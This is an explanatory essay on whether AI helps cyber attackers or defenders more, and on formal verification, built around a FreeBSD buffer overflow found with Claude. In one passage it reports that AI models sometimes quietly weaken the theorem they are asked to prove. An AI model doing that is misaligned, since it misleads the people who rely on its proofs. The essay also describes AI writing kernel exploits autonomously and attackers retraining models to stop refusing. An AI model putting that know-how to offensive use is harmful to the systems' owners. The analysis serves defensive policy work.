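# Does AI favour cyber attackers or defenders, and can formal verification secure systems without advanced AI?

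## How software is attacked, repaired and proved correct

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, and the data and machinery that depend on them, from people who want to steal, spy, extort or sabotage. Much of it concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or its setup that let an outsider break its security. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders usually respond with a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw.

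AI language models can now do a good part of this work for either side, including reading code, finding flaws, and writing exploits and patches. Researchers and officials disagree about whether progress in AI helps attackers more than defenders, and about which side will benefit first. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a precise specification for every possible input. Such proofs could remove whole classes of vulnerability before anyone exploits them. People also disagree about whether today's methods and AI models are enough to make software both secure and efficient in this way, or whether this will require much more capable AI.

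### The life of one vulnerability

In November 2008, FreeBSD, a free operating system, added code to check the signatures on requests arriving at a file server. The code copied part of each request into a buffer, a stretch of memory of fixed size. According to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, a technical report on the flaw by the AI company Anthropic, the buffer held 128 bytes and the function used the first 32 for other things, which left 96 for the sender's credential. The only limit on the credential's length was 400 bytes, so a sender could overrun the buffer by up to 304 bytes.

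The memory just past the buffer includes the address of the instruction that the processor will run when the function finishes. Anyone who chooses the surplus bytes can overwrite that address and so choose what the machine does next. This code ran in the kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the computer. Only machines that had loaded one optional module were exposed.

The error stayed in FreeBSD for seventeen years. In March 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model, and reported it privately to FreeBSD's developers on 19 March. He wrote that he was "like 99%" confident, but somewhat uneasy because such an obvious error should have been found long before. The model may have been Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, according to a critic's blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests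 Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026).

Discovery is the first point at which either side can act. If a criminal or an intelligence service had found the flaw first, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about or that attackers are already using when it becomes public. Carlini also wrote working exploits and attached them to his report. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that exploits help defenders by letting developers check whether a patch works. It also warns against "patching the exploit", where the developer blocks one route to the flaw without fixing it.

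The repair took a few lines. *rpcsec_gss* (Johnston, 2026), the note that accompanies the patch, describes a new check just before the copy that makes the function refuse the request if the credential is too long for the remaining space. Carlini had suggested making the buffer bigger, which would also have worked. A copy of the code in a library outside the kernel had the same error, and the patch corrected both.

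FreeBSD (2026) published its advisory on 26 March. Such advisories alert users to the patch but also show attackers where to look for the flaw. Three days later, security researchers at Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for it. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) reports that a working exploit was ready in about eight hours. Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the human was away from the keyboard for much of the time. Calif's researchers meant no harm, but attackers could have used the same procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that defenders in some cases have only days between disclosure and attack, and expected that time to shrink further.

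FreeBSD offered no workaround for this flaw, so each server remained open to attack until its administrator had either upgraded the system or patched and recompiled it, and then restarted the machine. Restarting a file server cuts off everyone who is using it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) observes that installing patches has historically taken much longer than writing them, because updates interrupt users, require downtime and occasionally cause outages.

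An attacker can exploit a software error from the time it ships until the last user installs the repair, but a defender can act earlier by preventing the error from shipping.

### A proof about a buffer

Stripped down, the FreeBSD function copies *n* bytes into a buffer with room for *m*:

```
copy(dst, src, n):
    for i = 0, 1, ..., n − 1:
        dst[i] = src[i]
```

The buffer `dst` has positions 0 to *m* − 1. A specification states precisely what a program must and must not do. A modest specification for this function is that it never writes to any position *i* ≥ *m*. This is part of memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not.

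The loop writes to position *i* only while *i* < *n*. If *n* ≤ *m*, then *i* < *m* at every write, so the specification holds. If *n* > *m*, the loop eventually reaches *i* = *m* and writes a byte outside the buffer. The copy is therefore safe exactly when *n* ≤ *m*, and anyone verifying the whole program has to prove this condition at every place where the program calls `copy`.

In the FreeBSD code, *m* was 96, but the surrounding code guaranteed only that *n* ≤ 400. The proof attempt fails because this does not imply *n* ≤ 96, and *n* = 97 is a concrete case that breaks the program. With Johnston's check in place, an execution reaches the copy only if *n* ≤ 96, so the proof goes through. Carlini's suggestion would instead satisfy *n* ≤ *m* by raising *m* until 400 bytes fit.

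Testing is weaker than this proof. Someone who tried the original function with credentials of 8, 40 and 96 bytes would have seen three successes. A tester who suspected the length could try all 401 values from 0 to 400. That would be enough for this tiny function, but only because the contents of the bytes make no difference, and the tester would have to reason about the code to know that. Without that reasoning, the tester would face 256^400 possible credentials of 400 bytes alone, roughly 1 followed by 963 zeros. Fuzzing, in which a program automatically feeds another program very many unusual inputs and watches for failures, finds many errors of this type, but it still tries only a sample of the possible inputs. The proof covers all of them at once because it uses the letters *i* and *n* in place of particular numbers. Testing by attack is limited in the same way as fuzzing, and CSET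 notes that the absence of a successful exploit is no mathematical proof of security.

CSET raises a theoretical objection to such hopes. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether some path through it leads to an exploitable state. The theorem rules out a single automatic procedure that works on all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. zoep (2026) remarks in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* that an enormous amount of software can be verified, just not automatically in every case. Programmers can also write code so that it is easier to prove correct.

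A more practical worry is that the specification may be incomplete. A function that does nothing satisfies the one above, because it never writes anywhere. To exclude it, the specification must also require that `dst[i]` equals `src[i]` afterwards for every *i* below *n*, and a careful author would add that the function never reads past the end of `src`. For a whole operating system or web browser, the list of requirements is very long, and nobody can prove it complete. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that people's expectations of a system are informal, so there is no mathematical object to compare the specification with. One can still prove that the specification has particular properties, such as keeping one program's data secret from another, which narrows the gap between the specification and those expectations but does not close it.

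### Who may write the proof, and what remains to be trusted

The argument about `copy` is a few lines long, so a reader can check it by eye. Proofs about real programs run to thousands or hundreds of thousands of lines, most of them tedious, and no human can reliably check that much. People therefore write these proofs in a formal language and run them through a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. In the example, it would confirm that *i* < *m* follows from *i* < *n* and *n* ≤ *m*, and it would reject a derivation of *n* ≤ 96 from *n* ≤ 400.

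The checker applies the same rules to a proof whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it, which is why formal verification suits AI rather well. Language models make confident mistakes. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for years in ordinary code, but in a formal proof the checker rejects it and the model tries again. zoep, who works on a verified compiler, describes Claude writing a 7,800-line proof in about four days by running the checker, reading the errors and revising.

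However, zoep also reports that models sometimes quietly weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. In the buffer example, a model that could not establish safety for all credentials might slip in the assumption that *n* ≤ 50. The checker would correctly accept the result, since the weaker theorem is true, but that theorem would not cover the 400-byte request. Somebody still has to read what the theorem claims, though not the thousands of lines beneath it.

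The statement of the theorem is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the proof checker, the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, unless the compiler has its own proof, as a few do. Even if `copy` is perfect, an unverified part of the same program can still do damage if it can write to the same memory. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* acknowledges that one always has to trust something, and argues that the benefit of verification is a much shorter list of things to trust.

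Such proofs are rare mainly because they have required so much labour that most companies found it cheaper to live with bugs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes the work as requiring PhD-level training, and counts 23 lines of proof for every line of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed the first such proof in 2009.

### What the offence-defence balance measures

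Attack and defence can also be compared in terms of labour and cost. The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed, compared with how much defenders must spend to stop them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the idea to military and strategic studies, where scholars used it to ask whether the weapons of the day made conquest easy. Lohn cites a rule of thumb from land warfare that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. In computer security, many people assume that the attacker has the advantage.

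The usual argument that attackers have the advantage is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender must find and repair them all. Larger, more complex systems contain more flaws, so the defender is less likely to reach every one first. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that most attacks require several actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. The defender also has complete access to the system and can rearrange it, which the attacker cannot.

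Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that cost alone is the wrong measure. She compares two differences:

(benefit of offence − cost of offence) with (benefit of defence − cost of defence).

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the computer attack by which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment machinery. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, so the defence came out ahead on cost. The attack set the programme back by less than three months. But each side valued Iran's programme so highly that its own costs were small by comparison and would not have deterred a determined attacker. Slayton concludes that the balance can be assessed only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries, and not for cyberspace as a whole.

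The FreeBSD flaw shows how an attacker's prospects depend on the target and the date. A criminal gang that will take any victim can look for unpatched servers, and some administrators are always slow to patch. But a foreign intelligence service that wants one ministry's files has to get into that ministry, which may have restarted its servers the same evening. A bank with staff on duty around the clock is much better placed to act on the advisory than a small water utility with no security staff. Attackers' prospects were good in the last days of March 2026 and have presumably declined with each installation of the patch since.

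Lohn's paper is the most thorough attempt to work through this variety for AI. He collected nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, added 48 propositions by other scholars about the character of conflict between computer networks, and asked how advances in AI would change each. He lists 44 effects, several of which could help either side. For example, AI may write code that is more secure than human code, or less. He doesn't reach a single answer on whether AI favours offence or defence, and he calls the individual assessments preliminary. They also predate the models of 2026. His lowest level of AI progress, the "status quo", assumes AI is too unreliable to work without close supervision, which is already a poor description of Calif's afternoon with Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves the question open,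 and says the balance depends partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment.

### Three meanings of "without advanced AI", and four positions

Lohn also connects the two disputes. He writes that where a proof holds and its assumptions are sound, even a superintelligent AI cannot break the software directly and has to attack the assumptions instead. Unlike most defences, a valid proof does not weaken as the attacker becomes more capable, so it matters whether such proofs can be produced in time.

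Whether they can do so "without advanced AI" depends on what the phrase means. It can mean no AI at all, with people writing every line of the proof, as the seL4 team did. It can mean current AI, the models available in late 2026, as in zoep's four-day proof. Or "advanced AI" can refer to systems well beyond those models, which nobody yet has. People who agree about the facts can appear to disagree because one is thinking of the manual proof work of 2009 and another of a model released this year. What counts as advanced also changes over time, so a writer who said a few years ago that verification had to wait for more advanced AI may have been waiting for something that now exists.

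The debate has four main positions. The first is that AI helps attackers more, at least initially. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) is a prominent source for this view. The second is that AI eventually helps defenders more, because they can find and repair flaws before their software reaches an attacker. The two are compatible if the attackers' advantage is temporary, and the National Academies report allows for a stronger defence in the longer term.

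Heiser and others maintain that formal verification can secure systems without advanced AI, as long as engineers keep the critical part small. A Strange Attractor argues instead that verification needs more advanced AI before it can cover most of the software people use, because the labour appears to grow much faster than the code.

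## The case that AI helps attackers more, at least at first

In the National Academies report of June 2026, security specialists Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna expect AI to make both attackers and defenders more capable. They argue that in the near term AI speeds up attackers' work more than defenders', so attackers gain ground even while defenders improve. The report is a "rapid expert consultation", a format that excludes formal findings and recommendations, so its forecast is based on informed judgement rather than measurement.

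### Which work AI can compress

Before attacking an organisation, an intruder studies its machines, software and staff. To get in, the intruder then needs either a flaw and a working exploit for it, or a way to deceive an employee (social engineering). In the National Academies report, Bliss, England and Vigna argue that AI reduces the steps and time all this takes, and so lowers the cost and skill needed for a sophisticated attack. AI agents, models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, could go further by probing very many systems, trying rare cases and changing tactics faster than people can. An attacker can do nearly all of this alone, without needing anyone's permission.

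Defenders have to watch their systems, decide which alerts are real, coordinate a response and make repairs without breaking anything. A model can quickly read alerts or draft a patch, but somebody still has to check that the patch works with the organisation's other software, and several departments may have to agree on what to shut down and when.

AI can help one side more than the other if it can do a larger share of that side's work. As an invented example, suppose an attack and the response to it each take 20 days of work, and AI does its part ten times faster. If AI can do 18 of the attacker's 20 days, the attack takes 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 days. If it can do only 5 of the defender's 20 days, the response takes 0.5 + 15 = 15.5 days. The attacker becomes about five times faster, and the defender about 1.3 times faster. The argument that AI helps attackers more therefore depends on these shares,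 which nobody has measured well. The National Academies report acknowledges that there are no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that 57% of the 111 national security experts surveyed in 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said AI was helping attackers more in the near term. More than eight in ten nevertheless thought AI very likely to improve every defensive capability the survey asked about. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, respondents saw the most significant gaps in defence as institutional, such as speed of response and coordination, rather than technical. Bliss and her co-authors place the slow part of the work in roughly the same area.

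Cheaper exploits also change who is worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers have concentrated on widely used software because an exploit costs about the same to write however many victims it will have. If an exploit costs $50,000 to develop and each victim yields $500, the attacker needs 100 victims to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $500, one victim is enough. A small firm running unusual software would then no longer be protected by the cost of attacking it.

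Bliss, England and Vigna compare the present to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Buyers could easily see what a new system did, but not how secure it was, so security got less attention. Safer programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed only after major incidents. This is a reason to expect defenders to lag again, though we can't infer from it for how long. Bliss, England and Vigna think the stakes are higher now because the United States depends more on computers and AI capabilities spread faster.

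Developers could restrict access to frontier models, the most capable at a given date, to give defenders time to catch up. The National Academies report describes this as a temporary measure and predicts that it will become less effective as comparable models spread, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Zhuo and colleagues add that attackers who control a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests.

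### Does an attacker need to succeed only once?

The consultation also relies on the familiar claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Layered defence weakens that claim considerably, because the defender has a chance to notice the intruder at each action. Suppose an attack takes seven actions and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each. The intruder would then go unnoticed only about 21% of the time (0.8^7).

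But this reply is stronger for a single organisation than for organisations as a group, because a gang that attacks a thousand of them at the same odds would go unnoticed in about 210. Noticing an intruder also helps only if somebody responds before the damage is done.

AI might weaken the layers too. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that human attackers usually send instructions to the systems they have entered, and that this traffic helps defenders find them. His example is SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had compromised. Defenders identified the attackers' communications and eventually redirected them, which revealed the scope of the breach and stopped it from spreading further. An AI system that could conduct the whole intrusion by itself would need little or no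 such traffic, and might finish before human staff could react. In September 2025 Withers called such an autonomous hacker speculative. Six months later Claude wrote Calif's FreeBSD exploit with the human away for much of the time. That was only one stage of an attack, but Withers's judgement is probably out of date.

Even full automation might not produce a matching rise in successful attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that fear of retaliation, not a shortage of labour, holds some attackers back, so cheaper labour would make little difference to them.

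### The cost of being wrong

Current AI makes mistakes, and attackers can usually afford them better than defenders can. Take a criminal who will accept any victim. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and then yields *g*, attacking pays whenever

*p* × *g* > *c*.

If an attack attempt costs $10, has a 1% chance of success and earns $5,000 when it succeeds, it brings in $50 on average, five times its cost. The tool is profitable even though it fails 99 times out of 100, because the criminal can discard the failures. Zhuo and colleagues argue on these grounds that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers.

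Now take a defender who lets AI install patches without human review. If a good patch is worth *b*, a bad one does harm *h*, and a fraction *q* of patches are bad, the policy pays only when

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *h*.

If an outage costs 500 times what a typical patch saves, automated patching is worthwhile only if fewer than about one patch in 500 causes one. A tool that gets 99% of patches right would therefore do more harm than good. Withers cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update caused widespread disruption, as an example of what a flawed patch can do.

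The same applies to detecting attacks. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, note that a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work and a missed attack can undo the whole defence. Defenders can have people check the AI's decisions, but that brings back the slow human step. Withers warns that an attacker might also trick an automated system into quarantining part of the network or locking out its own administrators. An attacker can do more with such a system when defenders have given it more authority.

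This is probably the strongest argument for an early attackers' advantage, since it relies only on the evident unreliability of current models. It applies less to a spy agency after one ministry's files, because a failed attempt may alert the ministry. Defenders can also tolerate many errors when searching for flaws. If a developer uses AI to check a program before release and gets a false report, someone wastes an hour but nothing breaks. Unreliability holds defenders back mainly in automatic repair and response, and this disadvantage shrinks as models become more dependable.

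### The price of searching everything

Withers's other main argument could still hold even if reliability improves. A conventional security tool, such as a virus scanner, costs very little to run on another thousand machines once it has been written. But developers of the most capable AI models charge for computation each time the models run, and the models often do better when they run for longer. If the best protection requires hours of computation on every part of a system, the defender's costs grow with the size of the system.

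Suppose a thorough search of one component costs $1,000. A bank with 10,000 components would pay $10 million to search them all, and would have to pay again as they changed. An attacker could pick 20 neglected ones and search them for $20,000. The attacker may find nothing, but can then try another 20, or another bank.

Falling prices may make last year's model cheap enough to run everywhere, but it will miss flaws that this year's model finds. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, but that developers keep launching their newest models at tens of dollars per million output tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). He adds that large programs contain so many flaws that a stronger search will keep finding more.

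This hurts defenders most when each has to search separately. But many organisations run the same software, so its maker can search once for all of them, and Withers counts this sharing among the defenders' advantages. His argument applies best to custom software and to the way each organisation has connected its systems, because no one else will pay to search those. He also says that it matters most against well-funded attackers, and only if the best tools continue to benefit from heavy spending.

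The balance also depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Potter and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders may find different ones, because AI searches involve chance. If a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and repairs 60, and the attacker independently finds 20, about 8 of the attacker's finds will still work. If the defender's model is stronger and its 60 include all 20 of the attacker's, none will. Much of the dispute depends on how far the two sets overlap, which Withers regards as an open empirical question.

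Bliss, England and Vigna, writing for the National Academies, expect attackers to gain first and defenders perhaps later. Withers, in his CNAS report, thinks that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but warns that this could reverse as the best models become more expensive to run. He says he gives the reversal more space because it would be so damaging, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger. On his account, the attackers' advantage might come later and last longer, so his report only partly supports the idea of a temporary early advantage.

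### Marginal risk and what experts expect

Potter and colleagues, from two University of California campuses and Google, tried to separate AI's effect from the rest of cybercrime by counting only marginal risk, meaning threats that AI creates or amplifies beyond what attackers could already do. A fraudulent email written with AI adds no marginal risk if the criminal would have sent the same email anyway, but AI does add risk if it makes such emails cheaper, more numerous or more convincing.

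One review divided attacks on computer systems into seven steps and defence into five. It then sorted 183 papers and reports, published between 2021 and August 2025, by whether AI had shown no effect on a step, an effect in research only, some effect in practice or a large one. The practical effects were clearest in attacks on people. In one Hong Kong case, criminals used AI-generated video to impersonate a chief financial officer on a call and stole $25 million. For most steps of an attack on a system, the evidence still came mainly from research. Defenders were already using AI to test software and detect attacks, but the review found no work on using it to deploy repairs.

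This fits the claim that repair is hard to speed up, but published work gives an incomplete picture. Companies may automate repairs without writing papers about it, and attackers rarely publish their methods. Some of the figures in the review also cannot show that AI was responsible. For example, the 135% rise it cites in advanced social engineering attacks in the weeks after ChatGPT's release could have had other causes.

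Potter and colleagues also observe that many defensive tools can be used for attack. A program that finds flaws in one's own software can find them in someone else's, and a system that installs patches automatically could install malicious software. Both sides gain these tools, so the argument that they favour attackers also depends on attackers being able to use them sooner and with less care.

The team then surveyed researchers and practitioners in AI and security. They emailed colleagues and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished. Respondents rated who would benefit more from AI on a scale from 0 (only attackers) to 50 (both equally) to 100 (only defenders).

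| Years ahead | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Attackers' advantage as the paper reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2 | 25.3 | 31.7% |
| 5 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 49.8 | 26.0 | 0.46% |

Each percentage is the mean's distance below 50, divided by 50, so a mean 15.8 points below 50 gives about 32%. The percentages are not probabilities, and they do not mean that attacks will rise by a third.

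No question had more than 46 answers. Even with 46, the two-year mean would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, which puts it clearly below parity. The five-year mean would be only about two standard errors below parity, so that result is much less certain. A bigger problem is that the respondents were the authors' colleagues and their colleagues' colleagues, who may share a view that other specialists do not. The answers also predate the 2026 models.

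Respondents disagreed widely. About 29% expected defenders to benefit more even within two years; one argued that most attacks exploit basic failings, such as known flaws left unpatched, which AI could help to correct cheaply. The mean ten-year forecast is almost exactly at parity, but individual forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26. The comparison between tasks may be more robust. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI's current effectiveness at 3.2 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them, and at 3.7 for attacking people and 2.4 for protecting them.

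### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI may also help attackers who don't use it, if programmers use it to write software that contains more flaws in total. This could happen even if AI writes safer code than people do, because the number of new flaws depends on the amount of new code as well as the number of flaws per line. If AI doubled the amount of new code and reduced the rate of flaws by 30%, there would still be 40% more new flaws than before (2 × 0.7 = 1.4).

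The measured evidence in Potter and colleagues' review is thin. They summarise four sets of test tasks, CyberSecEval, SecCodePLT, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, in which models write code in situations where known kinds of flaw are likely to arise. Both commercial and open models produced vulnerable code. Stronger models produced it more often, which the reviewers attribute to those models understanding and carrying out the tasks better. This counts against the hope that security will improve automatically as models do.

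But tests designed around difficult situations don't measure how often AI introduces flaws in ordinary work. The summary also doesn't compare AI with human programmers on the same tasks, and the tests predate current models. The results are a reason to check AI-written code for flaws. We don't know whether AI has increased the total number of flaws in the world's software, and new flaws help attackers only if attackers find them before the software's owners do.

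### What would count against the position

Most of the people who make this case expect defenders to recover. Bliss, England and Vigna think AI could eventually let defenders search, repair and monitor continuously, and that defenders would benefit most because they can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can. They say this depends on sustained investment and coordination. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), the press release for their report, England calls the long-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" and says the task is to shorten the period before conditions improve.

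The authors do not say how long the near term is, so their position is difficult to refute. The two-year period in Potter and colleagues' question is a more useful deadline. The argument about compression would be seriously weakened if, within about two years, the time defenders take to patch a known flaw shrank by as large a factor as the time attackers take to write an exploit. It would be weakened further if successful intrusions became rarer among small organisations even as criminals gained access to models as capable as defenders'. Widespread automatic patching without more outages would undermine the argument about error. Withers's argument about cost would fail if cheap models found nearly every flaw that expensive ones find.

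A rise in reported vulnerabilities would be weak evidence that AI helps attackers more, because defenders may be finding them first. A steady number of attacks would not refute the claim either, because attackers may have gained abilities they are not yet using.

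## The case that AI helps defenders more in the end

Bliss, England and Vigna, among others, expect defenders to overtake attackers eventually. The main reason is that any version of a program contains a limited number of vulnerabilities. The program's owner has the complete source code and can search it before anyone else receives a copy. A single patch then removes a flaw for every user who installs the update, whereas an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until somebody repairs it. If owners can search thoroughly enough at a low enough cost, attackers will have few vulnerabilities left to find.

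Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, makes this argument in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). His team had just fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Holley writes that the industry had long quietly accepted that it could not eliminate exploits, and instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Automatic tools missed flaws that experts could find by reading the code, so an attacker could pay for months of expert work and find one the defenders had missed. Holley says his team has seen no kind of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. If he is right, paying for that work now gives attackers much less of an advantage, because defenders can search equally well and cheaply.

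"The defects are finite", Holley writes, and he expects defenders to be able to find them all. Mozilla's own figures give reason to doubt, for now, that they can. An earlier scan with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes, and Mythos Preview then found 271 more flaws. A later model could likewise find many that Mythos Preview missed. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a news item about Holley's post, pointed out that Mozilla had not run the two models under the same conditions, so some of the difference may come from a longer or better organised search.

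Another LWN reader wondered how many false reports Mozilla had to discard to get 271 real ones. It may have discarded very few for memory errors, because a standard tool can confirm these by running the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 flaws the team sent to Mozilla while testing Opus 4.6 were real.

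### Why more searching can help attackers first

Easier searching helps both attackers and defenders, but not equally at every stage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* how the balance changes when both sides invest more. One of their examples is a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

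They found a similar pattern in a model of zero-days. The attacker's success is the number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. *N* is the total number of flaws, and *A* and *D* are the effort that attacker and defender put into searching, in units that each yield one discovery on average. Then

expected zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws that the defender misses. If both sides make the same effort and each finds any particular flaw with probability *p*, the formula becomes *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*). As an illustration, take a program with 100 flaws:

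| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws still open after the defender's patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 1 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of a system's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so nearly all the flaws attackers find stay unpatched. As both sides get better at searching, the number of unpatched flaws attackers find grows until each side is finding half of all the flaws. After that, further improvement on both sides reduces the number. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

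The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. If the defender finds 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs only two units of effort to expect to find one zero-day, a twenty-fifth of what the defender used. That rises to 100 units, slightly more than the defender used, once the defender has found 99.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as equivalent to more investment, so AI progress moves both sides down the table. Two people who disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders may therefore accept the same model and differ only on which row describes today's software.

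An average of one open flaw is still not safe, because one may be all the attacker needs. In the last row, the chance that at least one flaw remains open is about 63%, and it falls to about 10% only when each side finds 99.9% of the flaws. Layers of defence reduce the risk. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment meant to contain any damage, so attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with a flaw in the sandbox. If each layer has 50 of the 100 flaws and the attacker needs one in each, the chance that the attacker has such a pair in the last row is about 15%.

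### When the two sides differ

The table assumes that the two sides have equally good tools. If the attacker finds each of *N* flaws with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, the attacker finds *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws that the defender misses. With 100 flaws, a defender who finds 90% and an attacker who finds half, that number is 5. If they swap tools, it is 45. Anthropic tried to give defenders the better tools by initially offering Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing.

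If the two searches are independent, their order doesn't change how many flaws the attacker can use in the end, because an attacker who finds half of all flaws will find half of those the owner missed. But searching first lets the owner fix flaws before the attacker can use them. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws. If the owner searches and repairs before release, the attacker never has more than about 9 to use. If both start after release, the attacker may have as many as 90 until the patches arrive.

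The assumption that attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities independently is a strong one. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders benefit when both sides find more of the same vulnerabilities, and suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do. They therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, since this overlap could offset the attacker's early gain.

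Past evidence pointed to very little overlap. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, so finding and repairing flaws hardly reduces the attacker's supply. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart examined zero-days held by a private research group. The data covered 207 flaws from 2002 to 2016, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of Black Hat conference slides on the research. Motherboard reported the result under the headline *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this supports Rescorla, though not conclusively. But their model also predicts low overlap when each side finds only a small part of the stock, as in the top row of the table, so we can infer little from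 this evidence about what happens when searches become much more thorough.

AI searchers may overlap more in the flaws they find. Carlini and colleagues assign each copy of Mythos Preview to a different file, partly so that the copies don't find the same flaw hundreds of times. This suggests that copies of one model tend to find the same flaws when left alone. An attacker can also spread copies across files, but would still be searching with similar strengths and blind spots. Mozilla says it is getting more duplicate reports of security flaws, and it now gives its own automatic tools seven days to find new flaws before outside researchers can claim a reward. The rise in duplicates could come from similar tools or from more people searching.

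Comparing the flaws found by two independent teams would give a rough idea of where a program lies in the table. If each team finds 50 flaws and only 5 are the same, each has found about a tenth of the total, which must be around 500. If 40 are the same, each has found about four-fifths of the total, which must be roughly 62. Teams with similar tools would tend to find the same flaws, making the program look more thoroughly searched than it is.

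The model also assumes that every user installs every patch. On a machine that never receives updates, all of the attacker's discoveries work, so the middle column of the table applies instead of the right-hand one. At *p* = 0.1 the difference is small, with 10 open flaws on the machine without updates and 9 on the updated one. At *p* = 0.9 it is 90 against 9, and at 0.99 it is 99 against 1. Progress that raises *p* therefore steadily increases the risk to people who don't update, even though it eventually protects those who do.

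*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. Internet-connected devices are in a similar position. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier notes that much of their software has no team to maintain it and that some of it cannot be patched at all. Even if defenders gain the advantage in the long run, many machines could remain permanently exposed.

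### Code that keeps changing

The stock of flaws may not be limited, because programmers keep adding code and new code brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave new flaws out of their main model, but they say the long run would decisively favour defenders if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones arrive.

A second example shows what this condition requires. Suppose a program gains 20 new flaws a year, and the owner's annual search finds and fixes a fraction *d* of all its flaws. The number of flaws levels off when yearly repairs match additions. Just after each release, users then face 20/*d* flaws if the owner releases new code before searching, or 20 × (1 − *d*)/*d* if the owner searches all the code before release.

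| Share of flaws found each year | Release first, then search | Search first, then release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 180 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 22 | 2 |
| 99% | 20 | 0.2 |

An owner who searches only after release can never get below 20, however good the search, but one who searches before release can get close to zero even though the code keeps changing. The objection therefore defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which defenders clear out old code once, but not the version in which they check every change before it ships. Carlini and colleagues rely on the second version. They expect defenders to benefit most in the long term because defenders will use models to fix flaws before new code ships.

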